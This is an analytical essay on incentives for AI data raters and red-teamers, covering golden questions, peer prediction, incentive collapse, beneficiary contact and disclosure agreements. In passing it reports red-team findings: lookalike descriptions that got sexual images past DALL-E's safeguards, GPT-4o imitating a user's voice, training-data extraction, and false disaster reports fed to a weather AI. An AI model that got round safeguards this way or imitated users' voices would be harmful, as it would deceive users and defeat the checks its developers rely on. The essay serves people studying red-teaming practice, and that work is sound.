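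The kind of harm that the organisers' instructions named affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the model under attack did. Changing the harm typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The examples came with the original five texts, which differed in other ways too, so they may not have caused the whole difference. The success rate doesn't measure how varied the attacks were. An example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, so it could raise the success rate while making attacks more alike. People might also respond to the instructions differently from an AI model, because they can get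 bored or worry about their hourly pay.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found a much narrower kind of instruction in some Chinese organisations. They interviewed 17 people who red-teamed AI systems or worked closely with those who did. One was on a team of four at a social media company, where each member watched for a different list of forbidden words and the team discussed only those words. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of them. A team that checks only for listed words can miss harmful answers that use none of them.

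Telling red-teamers more about a system can also narrow their search. One interviewee said colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults related to that training and became less creative. This is a reason to give some red-teamers full technical details and let others start with none.

### When the defenders are supposed to win

Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed knew what happened to their findings, because their managers objected to what they had found. Eleven said red-teaming began only after the software was finished, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious fault could mean expensive changes and a delay. One red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, the boss hinted that the blue team (the defenders) should win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on".

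Another red-teamer had tested an AI system for weather forecasts. The red team paused the sensors linked to it and generated false reports of disasters. At first, managers thought the entertaining fake reports might help promote the product on social media. Then they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The red team switched off the features that the attacks needed, but the defenders had no way to repair the underlying weakness.

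Red-teamers were often in a poor position to resist. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety. A company with that aim has little use for a red team that keeps finding new faults.

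These interviews show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is, because there were only 17 participants, recruited through social media and personal contacts. Several were university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Still, the accounts suggest that seeing the effects of their work wouldn't always make red-teamers try harder. The weather team saw the effects clearly and learned that management didn't want the fault found. Outcome feedback is likely to encourage people only if the organisation does something useful with their reports.

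### After the report

Outside experts who test models for OpenAI get more information than most raters do. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the experts' instructions may describe the model, its existing safeguards and the risks OpenAI most wants examined. The experts record the prompts and answers, say how serious the problem is and explain their judgement. Ahmad and colleagues say red-teamers should receive fair compensation, but give no rates.

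The reports sometimes lead to clear improvements. Red-teamers found that they could get sexual images past DALL-E's safeguards by describing innocent things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. They also caught GPT-4o imitating the user's voice, which led to new protections and tests. Ahmad and colleagues list four steps in a red-teaming campaign: choosing the people, choosing the model version, preparing the instructions and tools, and turning the results into tests. The list does not include telling red-teamers what changed. OpenAI does publish some findings in reports released with new models, so red-teamers who read them may recognise their own work.

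A report can also be useful without producing a visible fix, and from outside it then looks the same as a report that nobody read. When red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI studied the ability further. Sometimes staff must first decide whether an answer breaks any policy, or whether they need a new one. Testers of an early version may also report a fault that is gone from the finished model.

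Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, treat red-teaming as labour. They work at Microsoft Research, but their essay doesn't draw on a particular study or internal information. They point out that companies often talk about red-teaming as an activity and forget the people who do it. Some of these people are salaried employees who may be unable to refuse the work. Others are crowdworkers at outside vendors, or experts who receive free use of a model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Those who work for recognition may feel that an unanswered report leaves their work unrewarded.

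Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red-teamers identify have been fixed. They also argue that dividing the work up and keeping it secret can alienate the people who do it. This seems plausible, especially since red-teamers may spend their days imagining how a harasser or a trafficker thinks. Someone who finds that upsetting probably has more need to know that the work did some good. But their essay has no data on whether alienated red-teamers find fewer problems.

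Volunteers also depend on the companies. More than 2,000 people attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise the event, later published a report on it. Gillespie and colleagues note that organisers of volunteer events have to negotiate access to the models and rely on the companies' goodwill for the findings to lead to anything.

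How red-teamers interpret silence depends on whether they expect to hear back when a developer acts on a report. Suppose a developer acts on half of all reports and always tells the red-teamer when it does. A red-teamer would then have only a 3% chance of hearing nothing after five reports, and could fairly suspect that the company was ignoring them. But if the developer never tells anyone, red-teamers hear nothing even when it acts on their reports. A red-teamer who doesn't know which policy the company follows may easily assume they are being ignored and give up on reports that were useful.

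If developers don't tell red-teamers which faults they have already recorded, several people may spend a day documenting the same one. Red-teamers may also wrongly assume that a fault has been fixed. One manager in the interviews by Ren and colleagues told red-teamers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. That encourages new ideas, but if everybody avoids the old attacks, nobody will notice when a repair has failed.

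The closest parallel is the software bug bounty, in which a company pays outside researchers for reporting security holes. These researchers normally know whose product they are testing. They can check whether an update has closed the hole, and if the company ignores them they can often publish what they found, which gives the company a reason to answer. A contractor who doesn't know the client and has signed a secrecy agreement can neither check for a fix nor publish. Bug bounties often pay only the first person to report a hole, which discourages deliberate repeats but also leaves people unpaid when they couldn't have known about the earlier report. Nobody appears to have measured how unanswered reports affect the later work of AI red-teamers.

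Unlike raters, red-teamers who know which model they attacked can check for a fix by trying the attack again. A single failure is weak evidence of a fix, because a model's answers vary. An attack that normally works one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything. In contests that hide the models' names, participants can't reliably make this check. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models, but a participant whose attack later stopped working might have been facing a different model.

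Regular contests could make progress easier to see. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. The report also describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by several AI developers, for attacks on the software that runs AI agents in real products. Red-teamers who can use those products afterwards can check whether an attack still works, even if the developer never replies.

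## Checking raters and rewarding accuracy

A vendor can check labels and pay more for good ones without telling raters what their labels change. In the earlier example of pay per comparison, taking care was worthwhile for a rater if 0.15(m + cL) ≥ 0.50, where m is the rater's own value for a correct label, c is the share of labels checked and L is the loss from a wrong one. Hiding the impact may lower m, but the vendor can compensate by raising c or L if it has a way to identify wrong labels.

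### Golden questions, step by step

The vendor first has to choose the golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a golden question for preference data should have an almost certain answer and look like the ordinary comparisons around it. To find them cheaply, they have a reward model score both answers to each prompt, then keep the comparisons on which it is most confident. On most of the six labeled datasets they tested, the reward model's choice matched the existing label in over 90% of the most confident tenth of comparisons. Human experts can then remove any that look doubtful.

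Next, the vendor mixes the golden questions into the work. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred of them, because raters can exploit a small set more easily.

The vendor can then estimate how carefully each rater works. In one model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater reads a share θ of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If raters always get a golden question right when they read it, the expected share of correct answers is (1 + θ)/2. So if a rater gets 17 out of 20 golden questions right, the best estimate is that they read about 70% of the comparisons. The margin of error is about 30 points either way, and would still be about 14 points with 100 golden questions, so a vendor shouldn't dismiss anyone over one mediocre score.

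The last step is to set the bonus, which Liu and colleagues treat as a game. The company first announces a base payment, a test and a bonus for passing it. The rater then weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort and decides how hard to work, which the company can't see.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a batch has 400 comparisons paid at $0.50 each. Twenty of them are golden questions, and a rater who gets at least 17 of those right earns a bonus. A careful rater gets 95% of golden questions right and passes 98% of the time, while a hurried one gets 75% right and passes 23% of the time. Being careful takes two extra minutes per comparison, or about 13 hours per batch, and the rater could earn $200 elsewhere in that time. If each rater gets only one batch, the bonus has to be about $265 to make up for those lost earnings. That is more than the $200 base payment, but it raises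 the careful rater's pay from $7.50 an hour to about $17. Golden questions can therefore make careful work worth the rater's time at a fairly ordinary wage.

Raters adjust to golden questions, which limits how much adding more of them helps. With 20 questions, a rater who eases off from 95% accuracy to 90% lowers the chance of a bonus from 98% to 87%. With 200 questions and the same 85% pass mark, the chance is still about 99%, so easing off barely lowers it. The vendor has to raise the pass mark as its measurements become more precise. Liu and colleagues proved that, because raters adjust, the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks only in proportion to about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of roughly 2.4.

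### Sorting raters or making them careful?

Liu and colleagues also tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these were real golden questions that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

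Among people who saw real golden questions, those who passed got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, and those who failed got 81.1%. With the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Because the gap is wider with real golden questions, Liu and colleagues suggest that they may do more to encourage care. But the difference between the two gaps is about four points, which could easily be chance with so few people. The experiment shows that people who do well on two comparisons tend to do well on seven similar ones, which helps a vendor decide whose labels to trust. It can't show whether checks make people careful, because everyone faced some kind of check.

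### Questions that raters recognise, and questions of taste

Golden questions encourage care only if raters can't spot them. Someone who recognises all of them can answer those carefully, click through everything else and still get a perfect score. Raters may recognise a golden question because they have seen it before or heard about it from colleagues. Contractors on OpenAI projects already ask each other for advice on Slack, and a list of golden questions could spread the same way. Vendors therefore have to keep replacing the questions.

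The two criteria for a good golden question also conflict, since comparisons with near-certain answers aren't typical. In the Prolific experiment, the two golden questions were about how to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention and how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. In both, one answer discouraged the plan and the other offered some help with it. A rater who skimmed for the more disapproving answer would have earned the bonus. Easy questions can catch people who click at random, but they are a poor test of how well someone judges two plausible answers about tax law.

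Including harder questions risks penalizing raters for their taste. Liu and colleagues give examples they consider unsuitable, such as two similar essays on the history of the bed. If careful raters split evenly on such a pair, half of them will fail whichever answer the vendor calls correct. Half of those who flip a coin will fail too, so the question can't distinguish careful raters from guessers. If the vendor uses it anyway, raters may learn to predict the vendor's taste, just as they can learn to predict a reviewer's judgments.

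Letting a reward model pick the golden questions adds another risk. If the model scores long answers too highly, the longer answer will be marked correct in too many questions, and raters who just pick the longer answer will pass. The vendor can guard against this by choosing questions so that the shorter answer is correct about half the time.

### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their labels relate to other people's, so it doesn't require a known answer. In the simplest version, two raters judge the same comparison and each earns $1 if they agree. The vendor can use it on every comparison, including those too difficult for its own staff to judge.

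Suppose careful raters are right 80% of the time, regardless of which answer is longer, and make their mistakes independently. As in the earlier example of a biased reviewer, the longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons. The table shows a rater's average payment per comparison, before subtracting the cost of care.

| | Colleague reads carefully | Colleague picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
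| Rater reads carefully | $0.68 | $0.56 |
| Rater picks the longer answer | $0.56 | $1.00 |

If the colleague reads carefully, the rater earns 12 cents more by reading carefully than by going by length. But if the colleague goes by length, the rater earns more by doing the same, and both get the maximum for almost no work. They don't have to conspire, because each only has to guess that the other is taking the obvious shortcut. Even with a careful colleague, the extra 12 cents isn't enough if reading carefully costs 50 cents in lost time. To cover that, the payment for agreement would have to be over $4, which would also increase what raters earn when they all take the shortcut.

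Some versions of peer prediction subtract from two raters' score the rate at which they agree on different comparisons. This removes the reward for always clicking on the left, because raters who do so agree just as often on different comparisons as on the same one. It doesn't stop raters from judging responses by length. If the software shuffles which response appears on the left, two such raters agree 100% of the time on the same comparison and 50% of the time on different ones, so they still score far better than careful raters.

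Paying for agreement also discourages honest minority opinions. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) designed Bayesian Truth Serum to avoid this by favouring surprisingly common answers. If raters expect 20% of their colleagues to prefer answer B and 30% actually do, B earns a high score even though most people chose A. Prelec showed that if everyone else answers honestly, a person maximises their expected score by doing the same, even if they expect to be in the minority. This suits questions of taste much better than a golden question does, but raters have to make an extra prediction for each comparison and trust a formula that few of them will understand.

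### What incentives did for accuracy

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested fourteen schemes, including a penalty for disagreement and Bayesian Truth Serum, the two that later drew attention for improving accuracy. According to the full text in Horton's *Research Papers*, 2,055 people on Mechanical Turk examined the website of Kiva, a lending charity, in 2009 and answered questions such as how often its members rated one another. They received a base payment of $0.30. The researchers compared their answers with those of five research assistants, at least four of whom had agreed on each question.

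This task was more like rating than typing or marking cells was, because people had to explore a website and make a judgement. One group read that somebody would review their answers for accuracy. Others saw a photograph of one of the researchers with a thank-you note, or joined a team that competed for a bonus. None of these reliably improved accuracy, nor did bonuses for correct answers or for agreeing with the majority.

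A penalty for disagreement worked and a reward for agreement didn't, which is odd because both amounted to about 3 cents. Shaw and colleagues thought it helped to combine money with making people consider what their peers would answer. But both of these schemes did that, so people may have minded a loss more than they valued a gain. The truth-serum group also shows less about Prelec's formula than it seems to. People in that group read that surprisingly common answers would improve their chance of a bonus, and they predicted other people's answers, but the researchers didn't use the formula to analyse the results. The instructions alone may have made people think harder.

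A bonus of 3 cents may also have been too small to notice. Ho and colleagues tested this by asking people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Everyone earned $0.50, and some could earn a bonus by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. On average, each extra dollar of bonus led people to find 1.4 more typos.

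In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, with 1,000 people, workers offered a $1 bonus for accuracy found 1.3 more typos than those offered no bonus. Paying everyone the extra dollar regardless of accuracy worked equally well but cost $1.50 per person instead of $0.97. The statistical evidence for both gains was fairly weak. The evidence was stronger in a second task, spotting differences between pairs of images, where the accuracy bonus worked better than every other form of payment, including a guaranteed $1.50.

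The same proofreading experiment gives better evidence than the Prolific study on whether checks make people careful. Ho and colleagues guaranteed some workers the base payment if they found just one typo. Among workers without a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. This is the main evidence for the earlier point that crowdworkers on a fixed payment expect requesters to reject poor work. That expectation may be why announcing a review had no effect on the people who examined Kiva's website. It can also keep people somewhat careful when they never learn what their work achieved.

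The target for earning a bonus also matters. A target of 25% of the typos that others had found worked about as well as 75%, but people who had to find all of them did not do significantly better than people without a bonus, perhaps because some gave up. Raters who have to be 97% accurate against incomplete guidelines might react similarly. People who had to find at least five typos found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of other people's total, although both targets came to about the same number. This difference gives vendors an uncomfortable incentive to keep their standards vague.

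Bonuses did not help with every task. Workers who transcribed handwriting were already about 95% accurate, so they had little room to improve. Workers who transcribed recordings of people with strong accents got only about 75% of the words right, but a $1 bonus made no difference, presumably because they couldn't make out the rest however hard they tried. Similarly, a bonus is unlikely to help a rater spot an error that only a chemist would notice.

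Ho and colleagues suggest that an employer can cheaply predict whether a bonus will work by first running a small trial at a fixed payment and checking whether people who take longer do better. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, while in transcription there was no clear relationship. A vendor could make the same comparison on golden questions, separately for each kind of task. This wouldn't prove that extra time causes better work, because conscientious people may be both slower and more skilled. But if slower raters do no better, the vendor would probably get more from training or hiring specialists than from bonuses.

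### When the AI draft is usually right

Paying raters for accuracy motivates them less when an AI system suggests a label and they only have to check it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) studied a rater who can either accept the AI's suggestion or put effort into looking for mistakes in it. That effort improves the final label only if the suggestion is wrong, so the rater gains less from checking as the AI gets better.

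Suppose the draft is wrong 20% of the time and a careful rater catches three quarters of the mistakes. Care then adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, as in the earlier inequality. If a better AI is wrong only 4% of the time, the same care adds 3 points:

0.03(m + cL) ≥ 0.50

If the vendor checks 5% of labels and the rater doesn't personally care about accuracy (m = 0), the loss from a wrong label has to rise from about $67 to about $333. If the AI's error rate halves again, the loss has to double.

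Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse and prove that no payment based only on accuracy can prevent it. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the amount needed to sustain effort grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate formulas may slow this growth but can't stop it. The result applies to paying raters for accuracy on golden questions if the drafts for those questions are as reliable as the rest, since a rater can pass nearly all of them by accepting every draft. It also applies to paying raters for agreement, because raters who accept every draft agree with one another.

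Caring about accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because m is multiplied by the same 3 points. Without checks on raters, a rater would have to value a correct label at about $17, instead of about $3, for care to be worthwhile. So telling raters what their work achieved may also do less to encourage them to check as drafts improve.

The developer should consider whether the check is worth the money. In this example, each mistake that a rater corrects costs about $17 in time. That would be worth paying when the mistake involves a dangerous medical answer, but not when a rater chose the slightly worse of two jokes.

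The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant mistakes. For a small, random share of items, the vendor shows the rater a draft that it knows is wrong and pays a bonus for the correct answer. If 5% of items contain a planted mistake and a careful rater catches 75% of them, the bonus has to satisfy:

0.05 × 0.75 × bonus ≥ 0.50

A bonus of about $13.30 is enough, whether the AI is normally wrong 4% of the time or 0.4%. The vendor can plant mistakes by altering the AI's drafts or by reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Real mistakes are harder to spot because a rater can find them only by checking the draft, which is what the vendor wants. But they become harder to collect as the AI improves.

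For preference labels, this remedy needs another safeguard. Yin and colleagues assume that a rater who makes no effort accepts the draft, but because a comparison has only two choices, a rater can also reverse every draft without reading anything. That rater would catch every planted mistake and earn an average of 67 cents per comparison in bonuses, while ruining almost all the ordinary labels. To prevent this, the vendor would have to include drafts it knows are right and penalise raters for changing them. Written critiques are safer, since reversing a draft doesn't produce a correct critique.

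Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations based on survey and protein data, with no human raters. The full method, which also chose which items to send to people, matched the precision of the alternatives at 70% to 80% lower cost. The simulated workers responded to bonuses according to an assumed formula, so these savings are weak evidence of how real raters would behave.

Red-teamers who earn money only when a model fails face a similar problem, because an hour of searching is less likely to pay as models get safer. A developer could plant a few faults in a test version and pay red-teamers for finding them, which would reward searching even when real faults are rare. This goes beyond what Yin and colleagues studied, and red-teamers might get better at finding planted faults than real ones.

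### Judging the judgement of ordinary users

Developers also collect preferences from people they don't pay. For example, OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted to find out, so they may be better judges than a rater reading a stranger's question. But they gain little by choosing the better answer, and the developer can't easily insert golden questions into their private conversations.

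Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having a stronger model write one of the answers and a weaker model write the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. If careful people prefer the stronger model in a share μ of comparisons, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability:

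1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is 1 for a fully attentive user and 0 for one who chooses at random. If μ is 74%, a user who picks the stronger model in 31 of 50 comparisons (62%) has an estimated η of 0.5. With only 50 choices, the margin of error covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Cai and Li's method therefore combines the data from all users to estimate how common each level of attentiveness is, then uses that to improve each user's estimate.

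They tested it on simulated users, 400 in most of the experiments, who made 50 choices each. In all four main tests, dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive improved the chatbot trained on the remaining choices, raising its win rate against the untrained version by one to six percentage points. Filtering made no difference in another test, where two equally good models wrote the answers, because attentive and careless users looked the same.

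In these simulations, a reward model made the attentive users' choices, and the careless users chose at random. Real users don't all fit these two types. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, as would someone who asks only simple questions that both models answer well. Someone who always picks the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model writes more.

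## Showing people what their work changed

Checks and bonuses can give raters a reason to work carefully, but they don't show raters what their labels achieve. If a developer showed raters that their labels had improved a chatbot, they might value a correct label more, which would raise m in the earlier formula. If it also showed them which mistakes had gone uncaught, they might learn not to repeat them.

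A developer can make the effects of the work visible in several ways, which address different problems.

| What people see | Problem it could address | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement of purpose | Weak motivation, wrong guesses about what a label is for | A few sentences and the client's consent | Several experiments, with clearer gains in quantity than in accuracy |
| Someone who benefits from the work | Weak motivation | Paid time for a meeting | Small experiments in other jobs, mostly on quantity |
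| Results for a batch of labels | A belief that nobody uses the labels | Training a second model for comparison | None with raters |
| A notice that a reported fault is fixed | A belief that nobody reads reports | Staff time to retest and reply | None on later red-teaming |
| Public credit | Lack of recognition, no proof of experience | Less secrecy and privacy | A typing experiment with a badge |
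| Direct contact with researchers | Unclear instructions, isolation | Researchers' time | Comments from a few people, with no comparison group |

Of these methods, researchers have tested only the statement of purpose on work much like rating, including the tumour-cell labelling job that Chandler and Kapelner posted.

### Ten minutes with a scholarship student

The best-known evidence that people work harder after meeting someone they have helped comes from the organisational psychologist Adam Grant. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) studied 39 paid callers who phoned a university's alumni to ask for donations. Part of the money went to scholarships, but the callers never met the students who received them.

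A manager took 17 of the callers into a break room in small groups. They read a letter for five minutes in which a student explained how a scholarship had improved his life. The student then came in, and they asked him about his classes and plans for about five minutes. Another 12 callers read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and the remaining 10 worked as usual. The researchers compared a week of work before the meeting with a week of work a month after it.

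| Callers | Minutes on the phone, before and after | Money raised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108, then 261 | $186, then $503 |
| Only read the letter | 143, then 147 | $252, then $254 |
| Neither | 120, then 179 | $232, then $261 |

Most of the extra money came from more time on the phone. The callers who met the student raised about $1.73 a minute before the meeting and $1.93 after, a gain of only 12%. As in most of the experiments on sense of purpose, people did more work, with little sign that they did it better.

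The letter had no measurable effect, although it described the same benefit to the same student. This suggests that a monthly email from a vendor may not motivate raters.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Callers met the student if they were working when he was available, and the researchers assigned only the others at random. If the shifts differed in some other way, that could explain part of the gap. Some records from before the meeting were missing, so the before-and-after comparison of money covered only seven of the letter readers and eight of the callers who neither met the student nor read the letter. This last group also spent more time on the phone in the later week, and the evidence that phone time rose more among callers who met the student was borderline.

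Grant and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which students edited job application letters for "Eric", who was secretly working with the researchers. In the first, all 30 students read that Eric needed a job to pay his rent and stay at university. Half of them had also made small talk with him for about four minutes. Those who had talked with him spent 31 minutes editing, compared with 24 for the others. The researchers timed the editing but did not grade it.

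In the second, with 122 students, Eric stood at the door without speaking or smiling. The effect of seeing him depended on whether he needed the money to stay at university or only wanted extra spending money. If raters respond similarly, meeting a patient who relied on a chatbot's medical advice could motivate them, but meeting someone who used one to write a birthday poem probably wouldn't.

### Later successes and a failure

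Grant then tested the idea in other settings. In *The significance of task significance*, about thirty lifeguards read stories about their profession. Those who read about lifeguards saving swimmers became more dedicated and helpful than those who read about how the job could benefit them personally. Dedication and helpfulness are closer to the quality of work than minutes on the phone are, but drownings are far too rare for such a small study to show whether swimmers were safer. In *Employees without a Cause* (Grant, 2008), callers at a public university met a student with a fellowship, but Grant did not assign the callers at random.

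Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) report that the fundraising results held up with different callers, different scholarship students and different measures of performance. In one version, callers raised five times as much per week after hearing one student's story. But Grant ran these experiments too, so they aren't independent replications. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance. A developer shouldn't expect anything like a fivefold improvement.

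*Seeking to Belong* (Green, Gino and Staats, 2017) tested a similar approach with 180 groups of fruit harvesters, whose work is further removed from the people who benefit. Appreciative words from customers did not significantly raise productivity, but words from colleagues who depended on the harvest did, and the gain lasted. The researchers thought customers seemed too distant, while hearing from colleagues made harvesters feel they belonged. This is a working paper, and investigators have questioned data in some of Gino's other papers, so the study deserves less weight than the number of groups suggests.

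Raters are in some ways more like the harvesters than the callers, who can imagine a particular student getting a scholarship. A rater's label passes through a reward model and a training run before it affects anyone. If Green and colleagues are right, a few words from the engineer who trains the model may do more for raters than a grateful user's story. But raters who work for a subcontractor, under a code name, might not feel they belong to the engineer's organisation.

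According to *A field experiment on the impact of beneficiary contact* (2021), which studied US federal employees, most earlier research of this kind focused on undergraduates, call-centre workers and volunteers. None of these groups does the close comparison that preference labels require.

A meeting between raters and a user is at least cheap to try, since paying 200 raters $15 an hour to attend for 20 minutes would cost $1,000 in wages. The vendor should choose a user whose experience is typical, because a story about someone whose life a chatbot saved would give raters a false idea of the usual effect of their labels.

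### What volunteers hear back

Citizen-science projects, in which members of the public collect or classify data for scientists, have more practice at reporting results than AI developers do. In a survey in *Citizen science and marine conservation*, 98.3% of projects said they gave their results to participants. Most used newsletters, websites and social media, and fewer spoke to participants personally. The survey shows that reporting results is normal and affordable, even for small organisations, but it doesn't show that reporting makes the data more accurate.

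Segal, Simpson and colleagues emailed volunteers who had stopped contributing to 16 projects, with messages that addressed people's reasons for taking part. Those who got an email were significantly more likely to return. Similar emails might help a vendor that loses trained raters between projects, though the raters who return may be no more careful than before.

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Zooniverse, where Lyons and Zhang found that a sentence about the project's aims was associated with more accurate classifications. However, the sentence described what the work would do, and nobody later told the volunteers about its results.

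Explaining mistakes has a clearer effect. *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders* (van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes work with BeeWatch, a British project in which people submit photographs of bumblebees and try to name the species. In one experiment, 48 biology students identified 20 photographed bees. After each answer, 21 students saw only the correct species. The other 27 also read an automatic explanation of how that species differed from the one they had chosen, for example in tail colour.

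Van der Wal and colleagues ran two experiments in which students identified bees and received feedback. In one, students who saw only the correct species did not improve overall, while those who read explanations became nearly as accurate as BeeWatch's regular users. In the other, longer experiment, students identified bees in batches of ten over five weeks. Across both experiments, students who got explanations were more accurate and more likely to continue.

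This was feedback on quality, since the students learned nothing about how their work helped bees. The result fits the finding that Japanese crowdworkers did not get better at telling flowers apart when they saw only their scores. Computers can cheaply write explanations like those the students received once an expert has supplied the correct answer. But a preference label, unlike the species of a photographed bee, may not have a correct answer.

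*Citizen science project characteristics* reports a survey in which volunteers who often received individual feedback also said they had gained more knowledge and skill. But people who felt they were learning may have noticed or remembered the feedback better. The article also mentions volunteers in a situation many raters would recognise. They collected bees for a project and never found out which species they had caught, or whether they had caught any bees at all.

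Van der Wal and colleagues noted that most projects report only occasionally, and only on the project as a whole, which doesn't help individuals learn. A developer's reports on the results for a batch of labels would have the same limitation.

### What a developer could tell raters

A batch report could be short. For example, it might list the 12,000 comparisons that raters finished in March and the 9,000 that the developer used. It could also include a test result, such as that a model trained on those 9,000 comparisons invented a source in 6% of its answers, compared with 9% for a model trained without them.

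The first figure would reassure raters who suspect that nobody uses their labels, though it also shows that a quarter of the work went unused. The drop from 9% to 6% shows them what they achieved.

The comparison is the expensive part. A new version of a chatbot may invent fewer sources for reasons unrelated to the raters, such as better training text, so to credit the raters accurately, the developer has to train otherwise similar models with and without the batch. On a test of 1,000 answers, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over two percentage points, so a drop of three points would be just large enough to report. According to Dzieza, labs already examine how a batch affects a model before they order more, so some of them probably have such figures.

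Direct contact with researchers needs less preparation. A researcher who joins a project's chat for an hour a week can tell raters which labels were useful and explain whether a "better" answer means a more accurate one or a more pleasant one. Anthropic's attack reviewers had such contact on Slack, but nobody compared them with reviewers who lacked it. Researchers would have to be careful about sharing their own tastes, because raters could learn to copy those tastes.

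A developer could publicly credit willing raters and red-teamers by listing them in the report that accompanies a new model. If raters respond like the students hired by Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017), a developer that has already convinced them that their work matters shouldn't expect naming them to increase their effort much.

Credit may be more useful as proof of experience, since raters who can't name their clients struggle to show a future employer what they have done. A vendor could give them a certificate stating the subject, the hours and their accuracy on verified items, without naming the client. People should be able to decline public credit, particularly red-teamers who work on harassment or extremism and may not want strangers to know it.

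### Duties on both sides of a red team

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI red teams copy the arrangements of cyber red teams, which attack ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission. Before the attack, the red team and the owner agree on rules of engagement. These specify what the red team may attack, which kinds of attacker it should imitate and what it should deliver. They also set expectations for when faults will be disclosed, when the owner will reduce the danger and when the red team may publish.

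The red team then has to demonstrate the fault and make a fair case for how serious it is, and the host has to work with the red team on a remedy. The host should also protect people who test in good faith from legal action, let them publish after a grace period, and keep them updated on the disclosure. If the host sends no updates, the red team should consider asking for them.

Other companies may need to hear about the fault too. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data from its model. OpenAI patched the model, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this.

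The proposal leaves the two sides to decide how long each period lasts. An agreement might require the host to acknowledge a report within three working days, judge its severity within two weeks and send an update every month until the case is closed. It might also let the red team publish after 90 days, a common limit in software security.

Many AI faults have no complete fix, so a fixed disclosure deadline can be unrealistic. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and have made little progress on preventing it. Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure periods for such faults. They also recommend treating the general weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate fault. The developer could then tell a red-teamer that it has blocked a particular attack but that the underlying weakness remains.

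The proposal asks hosts only to report on the progress of disclosure, not to tell red-teamers whether a repair worked. The two sides could add that requirement to their agreement. Bug-bounty platforms for ordinary software already do something similar by showing people when a company has marked their report as resolved. If a contractor works through a vendor, the vendor would have to pass the news on.

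Sinha and colleagues argue for these duties but do not test whether they help red teams find more faults. They do show that the duties would change current practice, citing a review in which none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a stage for agreeing terms beforehand. Some teams may have agreed terms without reporting it.

### What could go wrong

Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Rivals who see a report that a model has improved at tax law can infer what the developer has been buying. Delaying the report solves much of this problem, because once the model is public, rivals can test its tax advice themselves. The vendor can also leave out the client's name or combine results from several projects, but the more projects it combines, the harder it is for raters to recognise their own work in the result.

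Notices about faults could help attackers. A red-teamer who reported ten faults and hears that the developer has fixed six learns that the other four may still work, but already knew how to exploit them. A developer can limit the risk by telling people only about their own reports and by waiting until it has deployed a fix. Publishing totals, such as the number of faults fixed in a quarter, reveals even less. Waiting doesn't help much when a fault has no complete fix, because the fault may stay dangerous for years.

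Raters might also use the results to steer the model. In experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool, people changed their choices just because they believed they were training an AI, and visible results would show raters whether such changes had the effect they wanted. Aggregate figures hide the influence of any one rater, but not of a group with a shared aim. If a tenth of the raters want a more cautious chatbot and the report shows it now refuses more requests, they will know they are succeeding.

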